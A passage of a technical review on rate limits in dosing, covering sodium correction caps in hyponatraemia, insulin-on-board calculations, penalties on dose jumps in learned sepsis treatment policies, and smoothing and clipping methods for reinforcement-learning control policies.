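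These limits apply to the total rise over a day or two rather than to each hour, which matters in an emergency. For patients with severe symptoms, the UK Society for Endocrinology's *Emergency management of severe and moderately severely symptomatic hyponatraemia* (2022) recommends a rise of 5 mmol/L within the first hour, to relieve the swelling, and no more than 10 in the first 24 hours. Spreading the 10 evenly over a day would allow about 0.4 an hour, so the urgent 5 would take twelve hours. The word "any" in the panel's version also rules out a fast rise that spans two days. With separate limits for each day, a patient's sodium could rise by 10 late on the first day and by 8 early on the second, a total of 18 in a few hours.

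The cap also differs from a rate limit on an agent's actions because it applies to the patient's sodium, which doctors control only indirectly. According to Sterns and colleagues, sodium rises too much mainly because the patient loses water, rather than because of too much saline. Once the cause of the water retention goes away, the patient may suddenly pass a large volume of dilute urine, and sodium can then climb by more than 2 mmol/L an hour. A strict limit on the saline pump wouldn't prevent that. Doctors therefore measure sodium often, watch the urine output and sometimes give desmopressin, a hormone drug that stops the water loss. They also have to aim below the cap, because a measured rise of 8 mmol/L may really be 10.

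The original evidence for the cap came from small studies. In a 1987 review of records at two hospitals, seven patients with a sodium of 105 mmol/L or less had a rise of more than 12 mmol/L in a day, and four of them developed the syndrome. None of the six patients with a rise of less than 10 mmol/L developed it. A later survey of 40 medical centres found neurological complications in 14 of 28 patients with long-standing hyponatremia whose sodium had risen by more than 12 mmol/L in a day. None of the 18 patients with recent hyponatremia had complications, however fast their sodium rose.

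### Does the cap cost lives?

Since 2023, several much larger studies have found that patients whose sodium rose slowly were more likely to die. Seethapathy, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 3,274 patients at two Boston hospitals in *Severe Hyponatremia Correction, Mortality, and Central Pontine Myelinolysis*, and Kinoshita and colleagues (2023) studied 1,024 intensive-care patients. In 2026, a team led by the emergency physician Dustin Mark published the largest study so far, covering 13,988 patients. Kaiser Permanente, the team's employer, summarises it in *Faster sodium correction tied to improved outcomes*. All three teams looked back through hospital records rather than assigning patients to a correction speed.

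| Study | Rise in 24 hours (mmol/L) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Seethapathy and colleagues | under 6 / 6–10 / over 10 | 21% / 11% / 8% within 30 days |
| Kinoshita and colleagues | up to 8 / over 8 | 13.4% / 8.4% in hospital |
| Mark and colleagues | under 8 / 8–12 / over 12 | 24% / 14% / 8% within 90 days |

*Correction Rates and Clinical Outcomes in Hospitalized Adults With Severe Hyponatremia* (Ayus et al., 2025) pooled 16 studies with 11,811 patients. Rapid correction of blood sodium (at least 8 to 10 mmol/L per day) was associated with 32 fewer hospital deaths per 1,000 patients than slow correction (odds ratio 0.67), and 221 fewer than very slow correction, below 4 to 6 mmol/L per day (odds ratio 0.29). Rapid correction was not associated with a statistically significant increase in osmotic demyelination.

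However, patients' sodium may rise more slowly because they are sicker. Rondon-Berrios and Sterns (2024), in *Hyponatremia Correction Rates and Mortality*, note that advanced cirrhosis, heart failure and cancer all raise the risk of death and make it hard for the body to shed water. A patient whose low sodium came from a medicine may recover quickly once the medicine stops, with little help from doctors. In the Boston study, only 12% of patients received concentrated saline, so most of the fast rises probably occurred naturally. If low sodium were killing the patients who corrected slowly, one would expect them to have brain swelling and very low sodium when they died. The Boston researchers found that documented swelling contributed to only one death, a marathon runner's, and most studies report normal or nearly normal sodium by the time patients died.

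Statistical adjustment weakens the association between faster sodium correction and lower mortality but doesn't always remove it. When the Boston team weighted patients to make the groups more comparable, the benefit of a sodium rise of more than 10, compared with 6 to 10, disappeared. Kinoshita and colleagues found lower mortality with one method and no association with two others. But *Overcorrection of severe hyponatremia, osmotic demyelination syndrome, and mortality*, a study of two Brazilian centres, found hospital mortality of 16.4% in patients who exceeded the limit and 32.4% in the rest, and the association remained after similar weighting.

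Mark's team adjusted for many differences between patients. According to Medical Dialogues' *Faster Sodium Correction Linked to Lower Mortality in Severe Hyponatremia*, the adjusted risk of death or a delayed neurological event was 5.6 percentage points lower with a medium rise in sodium than with a slow one, and 9.0 points lower with a fast rise. The unadjusted gaps in deaths alone were 10 and 16 points. The measured factors therefore seem to explain nearly half of the gap, so unmeasured ones, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is dying, could plausibly explain a good part of the rest.

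For *Key predictors of mortality in profound hyponatremia beyond the correction rate* (2026), Nagase, Imaizumi and colleagues reviewed the charts of 546 patients and trained a model to predict who would die. The correction rate ranked 14th of 59 predictors, well behind signs of serious illness such as low albumin and metastatic cancer. That fits the confounding explanation but doesn't prove it, since a factor can predict death poorly and still be worth changing.

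The finding of "no significant increase" in demyelination is weaker evidence against the cap than it sounds, because the syndrome is so rare that most of these studies could easily miss a real difference. In a Swedish study of 7,600 patients, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, sodium rose by more than 8 mmol/L in a day in about half the patients, and six of the seven cases were in that half. The online supplement to *Osmotic demyelination syndrome in severe hyponatremia* lists 23 cases from the same Kaiser hospitals that Mark's team studied. In ten of them, sodium had risen by more than 12 mmol/L in a day, and the paper's full title reports an independent association with the correction rate. In eight others it had risen by less than 8, so the cap doesn't prevent every case. All eight had started at 115 or above, a range that Sterns and colleagues consider lower-risk than the very low values.

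The two findings are compatible, because fast correction may cause a rare injury and still leave the average patient better off. EBSCO's *Severe Hyponatremia*, an appraisal of Mark's study for clinicians, puts the incidence of demyelination at 0.12% to 0.17%, or fewer than 2 patients in 1,000. The adjusted difference between fast and slow correction was 90 in 1,000. Even if confounding explained 98% of that difference, the remaining benefit would be about as large as the recorded incidence of demyelination. This comparison probably makes fast correction look better than it is, because the records miss mild cases and confounding could explain all of the difference. It also averages over patients with very different risks. Sterns and colleagues note that in an earlier study of more than 17,000 patients, demyelination affected 0.05% overall but 2.6% of those whose sodium started below 110.

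Neither side has conceded much. Kaiser Permanente's summary reports better outcomes with faster correction even among patients with risk factors for demyelination. Sterns and Rondon-Berrios (2026), in *Revisiting New Data on the Mortality Benefit of Rapid Correction of Hyponatremia*, still advise slow correction for high-risk patients and describe the newer studies as confounded. (The argument is 40 years old, and some of the participants haven't changed. Sterns co-wrote the 1986 paper that named the syndrome, and Ayus was already writing about rapid correction in 1985.)

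A randomised trial could settle the matter, but the only large one so far did not test the cap on correction speed. In *A Randomized Trial of Targeted Hyponatremia Correction in Hospitalized Patients*, Refardt, Potasso and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,173 patients to closely managed correction or routine care. Death or readmission within 30 days occurred in 20.5% and 21.8% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 6.2% of the patients had a sodium level below 120, and both groups were treated under guidelines that include the cap.

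The case against very slow correction looks stronger than the case for ignoring the cap. The largest pooled difference in deaths was between rapid correction and rises below 4 to 6 mmol/L a day, which fall short of the expert panel's minimum. A doctor who treats the cap of 8 as a reason to correct as little as possible is therefore also breaking the guideline. On present evidence, a daily limit of 8 mmol/L seems hard to justify for patients at ordinary risk, but it still seems sensible for someone who arrives with a sodium of 102 mmol/L and a long history of heavy drinking.

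### Insulin that is still working

Long-acting insulin is simple to titrate. A common rule is to add 2 units every three days until morning glucose reaches its target, and to cut the dose by 10% to 20% if glucose falls too low without an obvious cause. Fast-acting insulin is harder to titrate because people may take several doses within the few hours that each one lasts.

Insulin pumps track "insulin on board", an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump in which this estimate falls in a straight line. If the user sets the duration of action to four hours, a 10-unit dose counts as 5 units after two hours, and the pump subtracts those 5 units from any correction dose it suggests.

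If a patient has a glucose of 240 milligrams per decilitre and a target of 120, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, the correction is 3 units. An hour later, a quarter of the insulin has acted and glucose is 210, still 90 too high. A calculation that ignored the first dose would give a second correction of 2.25 units. But 2.25 units of the first dose are still active, which is exactly enough to reach the target, so no second dose is needed. With the second dose, the patient would have taken 5.25 units in all and, without food, glucose would fall to 30, which is life-threatening.

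The danger comes from the sum of recent doses, weighted by how much of each is still active. A rate limit wouldn't catch this, because the second dose is smaller than the first and a change of 0.75 units looks harmless. A magnitude limit of 10 units an hour, like the one in GLUCOSE, wouldn't catch it either.

Designers usually combine this sum with other limits. The dose formula in *AIDCare*, a prototype diabetes app, is

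dose = min(D_max, max(0, meal insulin + correction − insulin on board)),

where D_max is a magnitude limit. The controller in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* works out how much active insulin the current glucose calls for. If the patient has less than that, the controller may deliver the shortfall on top of the normal background rate. If the patient already has enough, it may deliver no more than the background rate. Researchers have added similar limits to learned dosing policies: *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* describes a safety layer that suspends the infusion when active insulin gets close to a maximum.

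These limits work only if the record of earlier doses is accurate. If the user of the first pump set the duration at three hours when the insulin lasted four, the pump would count 3.3 units of the 10-unit dose as still active after two hours, instead of 5. The record can also miss doses when two systems give insulin to the same person. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that some calculators count only the doses the user requested, not the insulin the automatic controller delivered. Someone who forgets a mealtime dose and takes it late may then get the insulin twice, once from the controller and once from the late dose.

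### Waiting, stopping and coming back down

Refardt and colleagues' protocol is a compact example of a complete titration rule. Every day the trial staff compared the patient's sodium with the previous value and chose one of three responses:

- If it had risen by less than 2 mmol/L, they intensified the treatment.
- If it had risen by 2 to 12, they continued as before.
- If it had risen by more than 12, or by more than 18 in 48 hours, they stopped the treatment and gave fluids to bring the sodium down, with or without desmopressin.

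A rate limit corresponds to only part of the last response. It has no counterpart to the first, which protects patients from a treatment that is too weak to help. The middle response is easy to overlook but important. A rate-limited policy may take another small step at any time, whereas the trial staff needed a measurement to justify any change. That requirement would have prevented the overshoot in the one-day half-life example, where the level was already rising well on the original dose.

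Undoing a dose's effect is often harder than producing it, because it may require a different action instead of less of the same one. Stopping saline doesn't stop the rise in sodium if the patient is passing litres of dilute urine. Half of an excess of levothyroxine remains in the body a week after the last tablet. The insulin pump with "slow up, fast down" limits has the same problem. If the patient in the insulin example notices the mistake right after the second dose, the pump can switch off at once, but the 4.5 units still active will lower glucose by another 180. The patient needs sugar, which the pump can't deliver.

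## Do learned dosing policies become safer when sudden jumps are penalised?

In the clearest experiment, a learned policy recommended sudden jumps in dose much less often when they were penalised, but nobody has tested whether patients would have been safer. The experiment concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure). The best doses of fluids and vasopressors are still unclear, and in 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy that learned from past hospital records to recommend doses of both.

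In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) asked how often a policy of this kind would change the vasopressor dose abruptly. They trained one using a method that the AI Clinician's team had published in 2017. The reward was 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not, with smaller rewards along the way for better organ function and lower lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. They then compared the policy's recommendations with what doctors had done for 2,160 other patients.

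### The largest jump on a five-level scale

The policy could choose among five vasopressor levels, measured in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Level | Range of doses | Median dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 |

It also chose among five fluid levels, but the team left these alone because fluids take hours to act and norepinephrine takes minutes.

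Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, describe the hazard analysis behind the focus on jumps. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through the treatment process and asked how each step could go wrong. They found six hazards in giving vasopressors, including giving none, giving the wrong dose and changing the dose suddenly. A sudden change is the only one that involves two consecutive doses, so checking each dose alone can miss it. The team listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked line to a doctor who trusts a bad recommendation too readily. Five were faults in how engineers build the policy, such as leaving out information about the patient or training it without any penalty for dangerous behaviour.

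The team counted any dose change above 0.75 in one step as dangerous. Doctors usually consider doses above 0.5 high and rarely go above 1.0, so a change of that size takes a patient from no drug to a rescue dose, or back.

The threshold is less precise than it looks because the team calculated changes from the median dose of each level. Only a move between levels 0 and 4 exceeds 0.75. A move from level 1 to level 4 counts as 0.746, just under the threshold, although it multiplies the dose by almost 20. An actual increase from 0 to 0.45 would therefore count as dangerous, while a larger one from 0.05 to 1.0 would not.

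| | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 57 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The modified policy made the largest jump in 77.5% fewer patients than the original, but still in about three times as many as the doctors did. The 2021 paper requires sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and concludes that the modified policy meets this requirement, but it doesn't define "close".

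These counts include each patient with a jump only once, whether the patient had one jump or ten. Some of the doctors' 57 cases may have been sensible responses to an emergency, and the counts can't be used to tell whether the policy's remaining 170 were. The policy also never treated anyone. Each patient's readings reflected the doses that doctors had given, so the counts describe what the policy would have recommended at each point during the doctors' treatment.

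### What reduced the jumps?

Jia and colleagues added the relative change in vasopressor dose to the original policy's state and added a penalty to the loss, which training tries to minimise.

The policy uses a neural network that gives every action a score, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The policy recommends the action with the highest score. Most of the loss measures how inaccurate the scores are, and the new term is

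λ₂ max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0),

where V_change is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one, and λ₂ sets the weight of the penalty. The term is zero for every move except one between levels 0 and 4, for which it equals 0.036λ₂. This makes it a soft penalty, not a hard limit.

Taken literally, the penalty term in the published formula would have no effect on the network. Training works by calculating how the loss would respond to tiny changes in the network. But the recommended dose comes from an argmax, which picks the action with the highest score, and tiny changes in the scores usually leave that choice the same. Suppose the previous dose was 0, level 4 has a score of 9.0 and level 3 has a score of 8.5. Lowering level 4's score to 8.99 still leaves it the highest, so the penalty stays at exactly 0.036λ₂ and the calculation doesn't show how to reduce it.

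A programmer could get around this by using a smooth approximation to the argmax, or by applying the penalty directly to the score of the offending action. Jia and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on Q-values, which may mean they did the latter, but they don't explain how the calculation handles the argmax. Anyone who wants to reuse the method should check the published code first.

The team made both changes at once and reported no results for either one alone, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The original state already included the vasopressors the patient had received, so the original policy's jumps weren't simply due to missing information about the dose. The modified policy also recommended vasopressors less often, which by itself would probably have reduced the number of jumps.

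Including past doses in the state can also cause problems. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, examined a policy trained on ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from the records of about 17,000 patients (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024, *ICU-Sepsis*). The policy achieved the highest survival rate possible in the simulator, 87.5%. Gross scrambled its inputs one at a time to see which ones its recommendations depended on. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy had learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organ function. Such a policy could change doses smoothly, and so seem safe, even as a patient got worse.

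Jia and colleagues did a similar check and found that their modified policy relied mostly on sensible measures, such as the patient's organ-failure score. However, they checked only what determined whether the policy gave a vasopressor, not what determined the dose.

### Penalising dangerous combinations instead

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied the AI Clinician itself in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Working with some of its creators, they defined four dangerous combinations of dose and patient state.

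| Treatment | Patient's condition | How often doctors did this in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Very low blood pressure | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor | High blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 54% |
| Maximum fluid | Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 37% |

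They subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the training records matched one of these combinations, then retrained the policy. A penalty in the reward, unlike one in Jia and colleagues' loss, also lowers the estimated value of earlier decisions that tend to lead to the dangerous one.

Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 of these unsafe decisions, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929. Festor and colleagues describe the last figure as a 12% reduction compared with doctors. But the original AI Clinician already achieved about half of that reduction, and retraining removed only 1,150 unsafe decisions, or 6%.

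One possible reason for the small effect is that the AI Clinician sorts patients into roughly 750 groups and recommends the same dose for everyone in a group. If a group includes patients with blood pressure just below the danger threshold and others just above it, the policy can't treat them differently.

This approach catches some dangers that a penalty on jumps would miss. For example, a patient with dangerously low blood pressure who goes untreated for hours has a steady dose, so a jump penalty would not apply. But this approach would miss a jump from no vasopressor to the maximum if the patient's blood pressure was only moderately low, because that matches none of the four combinations. A designer worried about both dangers would need both kinds of penalty.

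Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions. They acknowledge that doctors probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions on purpose. After some brain haemorrhages, for example, doctors may keep blood pressure unusually high. The records probably also include some dying patients for whom doctors had chosen not to treat low blood pressure.

### Newer policies and filters

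A policy can also become smoother without a penalty on jumps. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, trained a sepsis policy under two kinds of constraint. One kind required enough oxygen in the blood and enough urine output. The other, which they call a guardian, kept the policy close to combinations of patient state and dose that appear in the hospital records. They also measured how much the doses changed over time. The policy scored 4.34 for vasopressors, the same as the doctors, compared with about 50 without the guardian.

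Keeping a learned policy close to what doctors do may prevent most erratic dosing, but the policy also copies whatever jumps doctors commonly make. An overall smoothness score could hide a few very large changes.

A safety filter works at a later stage, checking each recommendation and replacing any that breaks a rule. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) combined a filter with a policy already trained to respect four constraints based on sepsis guidelines. Before filtering, the policy broke the constraints in 22.88% of cases. The filter reduced this to 0.41% by changing about 21% of the policy's decisions. This suggests that compliance depended more on the filter than on penalties during training.

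However, a policy that breaks fewer rules doesn't necessarily save more patients. Before filtering, the policy's survival rate in the ICU-Sepsis simulator was 78.4%. Choudhary and colleagues report that, in this simulator, choosing treatments at random gives 78% and the best possible policy gives 88%.

ICU-Sepsis is also poorly suited to detecting harm from sudden jumps. If doctors gave a treatment fewer than about 20 times to patients in a given state, the simulator has too little data to estimate its effect, so it treats that choice as a random pick from the more common treatments. A jump to the maximum dose will often be a rare choice, so the simulator may give it an ordinary result even if it would be dangerous for a real patient. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice.

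### What happens between decisions

Jia and colleagues prepared their data as the AI Clinician's team did, dividing each hospital stay into four-hour blocks, so the threshold of 0.75 applies to a four-hour step. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compares policies that make a decision every one, two, four or eight hours. With one-hour steps, a policy could go from level 0 to level 3 and then to level 4. Neither change (0.27 and 0.516) would count as dangerous, but the patient would reach the highest level in less than four hours.

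A patient can also deteriorate between two decisions that both look safe. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) simulated one sepsis patient whose lactate had to stay below 8.5 millimoles per litre, and limited the number of decisions a policy could make. A policy trained with safety constraints kept the patient safe in only 0.6% of runs when its decisions came at equal intervals. This rose to 100% when the same training method could also choose the time of the next decision and left a safety margin for what might happen before then. Flexible timing was not enough by itself, since two methods that had it but lacked safety constraints kept the patient safe in only 25.8% and 3.2% of runs.

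The same group has since released *MedGym* (2026), a set of simulated patients for testing policies with flexible timing, whereas ICU-Sepsis uses fixed steps. MedGym tracks safety over the whole course of treatment. These simulators are models learned from records, so a policy that is safe in one may not be safe for real patients.

### How much can past records show?

Researchers who can't try a policy on patients usually estimate its performance from records of other people's decisions, which is called off-policy evaluation. Jia and colleagues fitted a model of how patients respond to treatment and used it to calculate the rewards in the table above. By that estimate, the original policy beat the doctors by 3.74 points and the modified one by 0.91, so reducing the jumps removed about three quarters of the apparent benefit. But if the original estimate was too optimistic, much of that benefit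 may not have been real.

Jia and colleagues also found that patients died least often when their doctors gave doses close to the policy's recommendations. This is weak evidence that the recommendations were good, because patients who need no vasopressor are generally less ill. If the policy also recommends none for them, its doses will match the doctors' in patients who were more likely to survive anyway.

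Festor and colleagues report results that raise similar doubts. They estimate scores of 99.5 points for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the doctors. They note that part of the drop from 99.5 to 90 is automatic, because the retrained policy's reward includes the new penalties.

Estimates also vary widely depending on the model used. Yan and colleagues estimate that their policy would reduce mortality from 6.3% to 1.4%. In ICU-Sepsis, which uses records from the same database, Gross calculated that no policy could bring mortality below 12.5%. The two studies cover different patients and estimate mortality differently, so the figures don't directly contradict each other, but a hospital would have little basis for relying on either.

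Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, could check such estimates against actual results because they used virtual patients. They trained insulin policies in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal studies. Some policies learned from the original data, with decisions at irregular times, and others from data averaged into two-hour or four-hour blocks. For policies trained on the averaged data, a common form of off-policy evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual ones. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had generated the data.

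Part of the explanation is that averaging can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. In intensive-care records, staff who raised a patient's insulin after a high glucose reading typically did so within about 14 minutes, so a four-hour block usually contains both events. Researchers often pair each block's treatment with the readings from the block before, which makes the high reading that prompted the extra insulin appear to come after it. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs. Evaluating a policy on the same averaged data can't reveal the error.

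The AI Clinician and many later sepsis policies also use four-hour blocks, so their estimates may be inflated for the same reason, although Frost and colleagues tested only insulin. The pump in their simulation could deliver at most 0.5 units a minute, but they describe no limit on how fast the dose could change. Their experiment is therefore evidence about how to evaluate a dosing policy, but it doesn't show whether limiting how fast the dose changes would make one safer.

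Trials in patients would be much more convincing, but they are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of healthcare policies learned from existing records, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three, including one on insulin for diabetes, had tested the policy in a prospective human trial. Two used simulations, and the other 45 relied entirely on past data. Jia and colleagues present their analysis as a step before a pilot study and a randomised trial. They propose that in such a study the doctor first chooses a dose, then sees the policy's recommendation and makes the final decision, so that researchers could measure how far the policy changes what doctors do.

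## How can a rate limit be built into a learned policy, and what does it cost?

Jia and colleagues penalised the largest jumps in dose while training a sepsis treatment policy, but the trained policy still recommended some. Researchers in robotics and flight control have tried a wider range of methods, from similar penalties to policies that cannot output a forbidden change. Most of their tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy learns to move a simple body such as HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (one leg) or Ant (four legs). The researchers report the return, the total reward from one attempt at the task, averaged over several training runs with different random starts.

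### Penalties in the reward

A penalty on squared changes is easy to add because it alters only the reward. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with penalties on higher derivatives, including one on jerk:

r′_t = r_t − λ‖a_t − 3a_(t−1) + 3a_(t−2) − a_(t−3)‖².

Like the second-order penalty, the third-order penalty is zero during a steady climb, but it can also be zero when the climb speeds up. If an insulin pump that had been off raised its dose to 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and then 1.0, it would incur a penalty only for the first step, because each later step is 0.1 larger than the one before.

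The team trained each version five times on each task. The table gives the average reward, with the amount of jerk in brackets.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,052 (6.8) | 1,977 (8.0) | 204 (2.5) |
| First-order | 990 (2.8) | 1,711 (2.6) | 102 (2.2) |
| Second-order | 937 (1.7) | 1,577 (2.8) | 185 (1.5) |
| Third-order | 725 (1.4) | 1,379 (1.8) | 230 (1.1) |

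The third-order penalty produced the smoothest actions but reduced the reward by about 30% on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The Hopper results varied so much between runs that the loss there could be due to chance. On HalfCheetah, the plain first-order penalty reduced jerk by 59% and reward by only 6%, which looks like a better trade-off.

The comparison also favours the third-order penalty in two ways. The score is based on jerk, which this penalty targets. And although λ was 0.1 for all three penalties, the higher-order ones penalise fast oscillation more heavily. If an action flips between x and −x at every step, the first-, second- and third-order penalties are 4λx², 16λx² and 64λx².

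Ahmed and colleagues also tested smoothing on heating and ventilation in a simulated two-zone building, where the policy set temperatures and air dampers. The equipment switched on or off 60% less often, which probably reduces wear. The team inferred the energy savings from other research on frequent switching rather than measuring them.

Reward penalties can also be unreliable. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) leaves them out of its comparison because their effect depends heavily on the task's other rewards. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that such penalties can even increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

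### Penalties on the policy itself

In 2021 Mysore and colleagues introduced CAPS, which puts the penalty in the policy's training loss instead of the reward. Training can then reduce the penalty directly, without having to learn how it affects future rewards. CAPS has a temporal penalty, which penalizes differences between the policy's actions in consecutive states, and a spatial penalty, which penalizes differences between its actions in a state and in a slightly altered copy of that state. The spatial penalty makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise, but it also discourages useful responses to small changes in the state.

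A successor called L2C2 (2022) looks only at the neighbourhood between one state and the next. Kobayashi, who designed it, now argues with Yamanaka that the idea was sound but the original implementation barely smoothed anything. They identify three faults:

- With many sensor readings, nearly every comparison state counted as distant, so it received close to the minimum weight.
- The measure of disagreement between two outputs levelled off when they were very different, so training had little to act on in the worst cases.
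- The method averaged over all the data, which let many smooth responses hide a few abrupt ones.

The revised version smoothed actions much more in tests with 20 training runs per setting. On Ant, however, stronger smoothing steadily lowered the return because that task rewards speed.

Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, drops the spatial penalty and keeps only the temporal one. It increases the temporal penalty's weight linearly from zero to its full value over the course of training, so the policy can learn to do the task before it has to do it smoothly.

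They also prove that the temporal penalty has some of the same effect as the spatial penalty. Suppose two states can both lead to the same next state, where the policy outputs 0.5. The temporal penalty pulls the outputs in both earlier states towards 0.5, and so towards each other. If those outputs are 0.4 and 0.6, and both states are equally likely, the average temporal penalty is 0.1², or 0.01. Two random draws from the pair differ by 0.2 half the time, so their average squared difference is 0.02. The proof shows that this average squared difference can never exceed twice the average temporal penalty. It doesn't guarantee that all similar states get similar actions, since some of them may never lead to the same next state.

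Ahn and colleagues tested CATS on five tasks with two training algorithms, SAC and PPO, and ten training runs for each combination. It reduced their measure of high-frequency movement by 63% on average. The gradual increase seemed to matter most on Ant with SAC:

| Ant, SAC | Return | Roughness (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Full penalty from the start | 2,572 | 0.29 |
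| Half the penalty throughout | 3,129 | 0.53 |
| CATS | 4,251 | 0.56 |

Applying the full penalty from the start reduced the return by 30%. CATS was about as smooth as the half-strength version, and its return was 36% higher. LipsNet++, a rival method, lowered the return from 3,510 to 2,344 on a two-legged walking task with PPO, and made both the return and the smoothness worse on a pendulum task.

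Some of CATS's advantage probably comes from how the team chose the settings. They tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves but took the settings for the other four methods from an earlier paper. Where they could, they also picked the smoothest setting whose return stayed above the lower confidence limit for the unsmoothed policy. So the finding that CATS doesn't reduce return is partly a result of that selection. They compared CATS with the original L2C2, not the revised version.

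### Making the change a constraint

Someone who uses any of these penalties has to choose its weight, and a weight has no obvious connection to what a motor can do. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, start from a limit on the change and let the weight adjust itself. Their policy learns during a simulated flight to follow a commanded angle of attack, the angle between the vehicle and the oncoming air. In slightly simplified notation, the constraint and the update are

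g_t = |u_t − û_(t+1)|⁴ / 8 ≤ ε,

λ_(t+1) = max(0, λ_t + η(g_t − ε)),

where u_t is the current command and û_(t+1) is the command that the policy would give in the predicted next state. The weight λ rises when the change is too large and falls when it is within the limit, and η sets how fast it moves. The technique comes from constrained Markov decision processes, which put a budget on an expected total cost. Li and van Kampen set ε at 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a change of 0.01 degrees per step.

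This is still a soft penalty. Li and van Kampen acknowledge that the policy keeps adapting and may briefly exceed the threshold. They protect the hardware with a wide margin, since the control surface can move 0.6 degrees per step, 60 times the threshold. The weight on the control-surface command stops updating whenever g_t exceeds 0.011, which happens when the command changes by more than about 0.54 degrees. They added this cutoff because extreme changes early in training gave misleading updates, but it means the largest violations don't increase the penalty.

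The method also replaces one sensitive setting with another. The team tried three values of η for the control surface, then tested the trained policies in seven scenarios with altered aerodynamics.

| η | Average tracking error |
|---|---|
| 0.0044 | 0.147° |
| 0.00448 | 0.277° |
| 0.0045 | 0.047° |

These values of η differ by about 2%, yet the worst error is nearly six times the best. With the middle value, brief spikes in the command kept raising the weight long after the policy had settled. The policy became sluggish and fell behind the target, then made rapid corrections, so too much smoothing produced some of the abrupt changes it was supposed to prevent. All three versions began with the same network weights, and another starting point might well have produced a different ranking. Still, some smoothing was clearly better than none, because without it the policy kept pushing its commands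 to their limits and followed the target poorly.

### Clipping after the policy

Unlike these penalties, clipping is a hard limit, and a designer can add it to a policy after training. If the designer adds it during training instead, the results depend heavily on what the critic learns from. The critic is the network that estimates the future reward from each action, and the policy improves by changing its actions to raise that estimate.

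Suppose a joint's last action was 0.3 and the limit is 0.2. Requests of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all become 0.5. If the critic is trained on the requests, its data contain three different actions with identical results. At best, it learns to value them equally, which gives the policy no direction in which to improve. The policy may therefore stop improving once its requests are well outside the allowed range.

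Liao and colleagues measured how much return can be lost when actions are clipped but the critic doesn't account for it. They trained a HalfCheetah policy with SAC, limiting three joints to changes of 0.2 per step and three to 0.5. Clipping with such a critic gave a return of 1,798, while their own method, DD-SRad, gave 4,290. The clipped policy's average change was 77% of the maximum allowed, compared with 63% for DD-SRad, so its lower return wasn't due to moving too little.

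A second version of clipping reached 3,796. According to the team's list of settings, its critic also learned from the requests, but training included a penalty, which presumably discouraged requests outside the allowed range. The penalty closed about 80% of the gap. With loose limits of 1.0 on every joint, clipping changes far fewer requests, and the gap nearly disappeared, with plain clipping at 5,582 and DD-SRad at 5,925. A designer who already clips a policy's actions could probably recover most of the lost performance by changing the training, without adopting a new kind of policy.

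### A policy that cannot exceed the limit

DD-SRad builds the limit into the last step of the policy. For each joint, the network outputs a number u, which can be anything. The method then works out R, the most the action may move in that direction:

- If u is positive, R is the smaller of δ and a_max − a_(t−1).
- If u is negative, R is the smaller of δ and a_(t−1) − a_min.

The new action is

a_t = a_(t−1) + R · u/√(1 + u²).

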